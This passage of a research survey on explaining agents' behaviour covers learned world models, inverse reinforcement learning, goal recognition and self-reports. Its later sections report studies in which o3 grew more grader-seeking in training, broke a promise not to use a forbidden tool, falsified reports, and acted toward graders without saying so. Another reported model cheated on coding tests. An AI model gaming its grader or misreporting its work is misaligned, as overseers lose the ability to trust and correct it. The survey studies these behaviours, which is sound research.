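where n is the number of observations and s is how often the most common result occurred. Treating all ten attempts alike would give 1 − 6/11 ≈ 0.45. Separating them by whether there was a wall gives 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14 without one and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 with one. The agent can then spend its moves on things it understands less well.

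A hospital robot could examine its lift journeys in the same way and might find that all the unexpectedly slow ones were at night. But real journey times also vary by chance, so the robot would have to avoid inventing a rule for every delay.

The benchmark score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. OPINE-World raised it from 1.5% to 78.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 0.5% to 84.3% for GPT-5.5. Removing the uncertainty scores lowered Claude's score to 58.2% and the number of games it completed from 20 to 12 out of 25.

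An agent can win a game without learning all its rules, so Courtis and colleagues also tested predictions directly. They gave the system a fixed record of 757 actions from one game, then tested the resulting programs on random play that the language model hadn't seen. The method revises each program to fit the record, but the programs predicted only 83.9% of the new transitions exactly.

For example, the system concluded in one of its notes that stepping on a plate moved a gate permanently. The record from the early levels also fitted a rule that each press switches the gate between two positions, because the agent hadn't yet pressed a plate a second time under the same conditions. When it did in a later level, the gate moved back.

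### Adding missing facts during a task

In these games, the agent can afford to experiment. A household robot has a job to do, so the method of Xiao and colleagues, called HUME, investigates only what it needs for the current request. In one of their tests in a real home, the request was to throw away a blue-floral bowl and turn off the living room light. HUME handles such a request in five steps:

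1. A language model translates the request into a logical goal.
2. The program lists whatever the goal mentions but the robot's PDDL model lacks. Here, that includes the bowl, its pattern and a way to turn off the light.
3. A language model proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps. Each states what to add to the model, which other hypothesis it depends on, and what the robot must do to check it. For example, the robot can check the pattern only while it's holding the bowl.
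4. A planner includes these checks in its plan. Actions that involve an unchecked object cost 10 instead of 1, which encourages the robot to check early. The planner assumes that every check will succeed.
5. The robot carries out the plan, using its cameras and a model that interprets images to judge the checks. When one fails, the language model proposes something else and the planner starts again.

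The robot first guessed that the bowl was on the kitchen island but found nothing there. It then found two bowls on the counter, picked up the wrong one, put it back and threw away the other. It pressed one light switch, saw that the living room light was still on, and pressed the other.

The researchers compared six planners. Three used PDDL, and in the other three a language model wrote the plan. Within each group, one planner had no hypotheses, one treated them as facts, and one checked them. The tests included 120 runs per planner in simulated houses and 15 in the real home. In simulation, the planners without hypotheses consistently failed, and those that checked their hypotheses did better than those that treated them as facts. The language-model planners also made basic errors, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, but they used GPT-4.1, and newer models may make fewer.

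Checking didn't always give the right answer. In one failure, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger, and the researchers note that the robot's grip can hide the front of the package. HUME also accepts a hypothesis without checking it if the language model gives no way to test it. One example in its instructions is the hypothesis that switching on a toaster toasts the bread.

All these methods still depend on people to supply part of the model, or on a convenient world:

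| Method | What it takes for granted | What could defeat it in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nabizada and colleagues (2026) | Complete engineering files | A door that nobody entered |
| Khan and colleagues | Named values for the whole state | A porter who isn't among those values |
| Courtis and colleagues | A world without chance and a fixed set of actions | Lift delays that vary at random |
| Xiao and colleagues | A starting model, reliable basic skills, and a goal that logic can express and that names the missing concepts | A tray that slips from the robot's grip |

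### A correct model can give the wrong reason

The household robot pressed the first switch because it guessed that this switch controlled the living room light. The switch actually controlled the lights in the kitchen and meeting room. If someone asked why the robot pressed it, a language model that had built a new model from the home's wiring plan might answer, "The robot wanted to turn off the kitchen light." That answer would be wrong about the robot's aim, even though the new model would be right about the wiring and the aim would be a sensible reason to press the switch.

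HUME can avoid this mistake because it keeps a history of its hypotheses and the results of its checks. An explainer could look up what the robot believed when it pressed the switch. OPINE-World also keeps rejected rules and the observations that led it to replace them. If the agent stepped on a plate because an old rule predicted that the gate would stay open, the explanation should use that rule, even though the agent now has a better one.

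The risk is greater when the explainer has no such history and a language model writes the whole model after the event. The agent's action is then already known, and the language model can select facts that make it look reasonable. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models are capable of building a model for a single question. The system takes a description of a sporting event, selects the relevant factors, such as an athlete's strength, and writes a small program to calculate the probabilities. Its answers were closer to people's judgements than the answers of a language model used alone.

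Wong and colleagues were studying how people reason, so human judgements were the right standard. An explainer judged by the same standard would score well for giving reasons that people find likely, whether or not they were the agent's actual reasons.

### Which checks can expose an invented reason?

The common checks on generated models answer different questions:

| Check | What a pass shows |
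|---|---|
| The syntax is valid | A planner can read the model |
| A planner finds a plan | The goal is reachable in the model |
| The model reproduces the record | The model is consistent with what has happened so far |
| The model predicts the results of new actions | It's also right about some situations outside the record |
| The model predicts the agent's new choices | It captures something about how the agent decides |
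| The agent chooses differently when a fact is removed | That fact influenced the decision |

Valid syntax and a successful plan show only that the model runs. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) notes that syntax checks give a language model no information about how well its PDDL matches the original description. Replaying the record and predicting new results are much better tests, but OPINE-World uses them to test the rules of the game. Testing a reason requires applying them to the agent's choices.

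Suppose a language model reads the records of 40 trips by the hospital robot and concludes that it takes the ramp to avoid crowds. An engineer thinks it takes the fastest route. On all 40 trips, the lobby was crowded whenever there was a long queue for the lift, so both explanations fit every choice. A day when the lobby is full of seated visitors but nobody is waiting for the lift would distinguish them, because the robot will take the ramp if it avoids crowds and the lift if it wants the fastest route.

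The engineer should record both predictions before the trip. Otherwise, the language model could change its explanation to fit the result, for instance by adding that the robot avoids only people who are standing. A language model could also help find such test cases, much as AXIS uses one to select what to try in a driving simulator.

One successful prediction may fit more than one goal. The fastest route may also use the least energy, so the engineer would need another case to tell those two goals apart. With access to the robot's program, the engineer could rerun an old decision with one fact changed.

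Even this can mislead if the robot had two sufficient reasons. Suppose there was a 5-minute queue and the lift was also reserved for patients. Removing either one alone wouldn't change the robot's choice, so the engineer would have to remove both before the robot took the lift.

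## Can an agent be explained by goals that nobody wrote down?

An engineer testing an explanation of the hospital robot can look up the robot's rule for choosing, because somebody wrote it. Many agents, like most of those in Overcooked, learn their behaviour from rewards, and nobody writes down their goals. An agent built on a language model receives instructions, such as "take this medicine to the ward", but it may not pursue them, or it may pursue other goals as well.

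We can't safely assume that an agent has the goal its developers intended, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) retells a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" fitted its behaviour equally well. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if someone moves the coin.

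### Too many goals fit

Researchers call the task of working back from behaviour to a reward "inverse reinforcement learning". In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a key difficulty they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, and every behaviour is optimal because none earns more than any other. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This method selects a reward but gives no evidence that the agent had it.

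Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Watching the agent in different environments can reduce the ambiguity further, as moving the coin does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, but show that sufficiently different environments can help under added assumptions.

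These results concern agents that choose well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the observer doesn't know how well the agent reasons. It divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward R and a decision procedure p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any errors of reasoning. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For every reward R, there is some p that makes the pair fit.

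Suppose the hospital robot always takes the faster route:

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing | Ramp 7 min, lift 9 min | Ramp 7 min, lift 4 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive as early as possible | Picks the best route for its goal | Ramp | Lift |
| Arrive as late as possible | Picks the worst route for its goal | Ramp | Lift |
| Do exactly what it does | Picks the best route for its goal | Ramp | Lift |
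| None | Follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation | Ramp | Lift |

Observing more trips can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same behavior on every trip. A day with a crowded lobby and no queue could separate "it wants the fastest route" from "it avoids crowds", but only because the engineer assumed that the robot pursues its goal competently. Intention values counted from observation don't solve the problem, because they predict what the robot will bring about, whether or not it is trying to. A robot that tries to be late and fails will still arrive early.

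Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the explanation that a robot wants to be late and always fails, although most people would reject it, perhaps because it seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing adds very little to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The last two explanations in the table need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest.

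This argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the empty explanations.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. People often agree in their judgements of one another, so they must share many such assumptions. It's less clear that the same assumptions suit a trained agent, which may fail in ways no person would.

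### Can a language model recognise the goal?

The task is easier if someone supplies a list of possible goals and the agent follows a sensible plan for one of them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on this task in four planning domains, including block stacking and deliveries by truck. Each model received the PDDL description, the starting state, the list of goals (about 14 on average) and some or all of the agent's actions. It scored each goal, named the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explained its reasoning.

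The researchers compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, a robot can't deliver medicine without unloading it, whichever route it takes. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions.

| | Correct with 10% of the actions | Correct with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
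| Landmark program | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score. This favors GPT-OSS in the first column, because it named about five goals per problem there, while the landmark program named 1.3. With all the actions available, both usually named only one.

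GPT-4o barely improved with ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues think it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and ignored the actions. Qwen, a small model, often returned no answer. The instructions didn't mention that actions might be missing, so some models treated the gaps as signs of an impossible plan. This omission can't explain the errors in the last column, where no actions were missing. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and newer models may do better.

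The models' stated reasons were less reliable than their choices. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that none of the goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. The models also wrote their reasons after their scores, so the reasons couldn't have guided the scores. An explainer built this way could name the right goal and still justify it with false statements.

In every problem, the true goal was on the list. If the true goal is missing from the list, a recogniser can only pick the best of the wrong goals, as the policy graph did for the braking car.

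### What a capable agent's choices reveal

An investigator who doesn't know an agent's goal can still give it goals and watch what it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is enough to recover an environment model from a sufficiently capable agent, even if nobody built one into it. An explainer could use that model to find facts about the foil that nobody has written down.

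The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the whole state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, as well as either-or combinations of such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 describes a perfect agent.

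Suppose the investigator wants to know how often the hospital lift comes at once when the robot presses the button. She offers the robot a choice of two tasks, both of which involve pressing the button on ten separate visits. Task A succeeds if the lift comes at once on at most r of the visits, and task B succeeds if it does so on more than r. The robot must start by turning left for task A or right for task B. It can't influence the lift, so a capable robot will choose the task with the better odds. If the lift comes at once 70% of the time, the odds are:

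| r | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from B to A at r = 7, which suggests a probability of about 7 in 10. It would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 visits instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide. The investigator never asks the robot for a probability, and the robot may not store one.

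An imperfect agent may choose the wrong task when the odds are close, which makes the switching point less informative. If P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the investigator's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

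The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned how often a door sticks or a balloon drifts into the corridor.

Agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action are also an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities through its choices, so an investigator may be unable to rule out any value from 0 to 1 for each of them.

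Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the third assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2.

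None of this reveals an unknown goal, because the investigator sets every goal. Richens and colleagues compare three tasks. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and behaviour, and their own method infers a model from behaviour and a goal. The robot might perform all the investigator's lift tasks well and still pursue something else on its ordinary rounds.

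The recovered model also describes the environment, whereas a faithful explanation needs the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this assumes something about how well the agent reasons, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

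### Making two goals predict different actions

A language model that writes good code may be trying to do what its users want, or it may be trying to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its work in training. If the grader rewards what users want, both goals lead to the same code. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two goals apart by changing what the model believes. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

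They train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that graders reward single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy learns the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers then count how often each copy uses single quotation marks:

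gap = rate when the grader wants single and users want double − rate when the grader wants double and users want single

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

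The researchers applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run at OpenAI that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. They made the same comparison for OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and found that only gaps involving the grader grew, while those between other parties stayed small. This counts against explaining the results by a tendency to do the opposite of what users want, which could also produce a gap between grader and users.

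A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught the model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The reverse | 24% | 9% |

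The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Someone who saw only the 9% figure could easily have concluded that the late model valued keeping its promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the method still failed some of the tests where the answer was known. A more independent check used a model that Redwood Research, another organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average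 gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The method can compare only the parties that somebody thought to include. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the extra training on documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs.

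### Does the agent's own account help?

Asking an agent what it wants is much easier than inferring its goals, but the answer may be incomplete. A language model can always give a fluent answer, and sometimes the answer is informative. For example, the late version of o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would break its promise because graders check whether the tests pass. However, it didn't always mention graders when it acted with them in mind. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of their reasoning records and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

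Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' statements about themselves are really about themselves. They measured models from six developers on nine sets of tests, for example on how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then checked how well various predictions matched the results:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
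|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions seem to have reflected a rough theory of how AI systems behave, but little special knowledge of their own behaviour. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

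*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that models' ratings of their own traits were inconsistently related to their behaviour. For several traits, higher ratings went with less of the behaviour. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models described themselves, and other models tried to match their choices using the descriptions. On average, the descriptions didn't help.

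Some models do report their preferences accurately. In *The Quine Test*, a model that researchers had given an explicit policy described itself well enough for another model to reproduce its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a fairly large model learned to act on randomly generated preferences and became able to report them without being trained to. But in both cases, researchers chose the preferences and trained them into the model, so these successes are weak evidence that a model can report a goal that nobody chose.

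An agent's statement of its goal is still useful as a hypothesis, which an engineer can test on new trips like any other proposed goal. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison suggests also checking whether a guess about delivery robots in general predicts the robot's choices equally well. If it does, the robot's own statement has added nothing.

### A description or a cause?

Suppose people can correctly predict a trained robot's choices on hundreds of new trips by assuming that it wants to arrive early. On one view, this is all it means for the robot to have that goal, and the goal need not correspond to anything inside the robot. It is just a short description that people use to predict what the robot will do. This may be enough for a nurse who only wants to know when the robot will bring the medicine.

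Such descriptions are too easy to find. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random. A description that has worked so far may also fail in new conditions. For example, "it wants the coin" fails when the coin moves.

On the other view, saying that an agent has a goal means that something inside it represents a result and causes it to make choices that favour that result. Altering that part should therefore alter the choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons to examine an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well while doing so is useful to it.

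There is some evidence of such causes. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which altering Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, what researchers find inside a model may not match the words people use for goals. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how closely the "grader" in their documents has to match the model's own concept.

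Changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did, so those beliefs were among the causes of its behaviour. Their experiment established this without examining the model's internals. This is stronger evidence than a successful prediction, but it doesn't show how the model represents its goal or whether it has a single goal.

A faithful explanation makes a causal claim, and a listener will probably hear "I took the ramp because I wanted to arrive early" as causal. If the only evidence is that the robot usually picks the faster route, the explainer could say instead, "This robot usually takes the faster route, and today that was the ramp." The nurse can still use this answer to predict the next delivery, and it doesn't attribute an untested goal to the robot.
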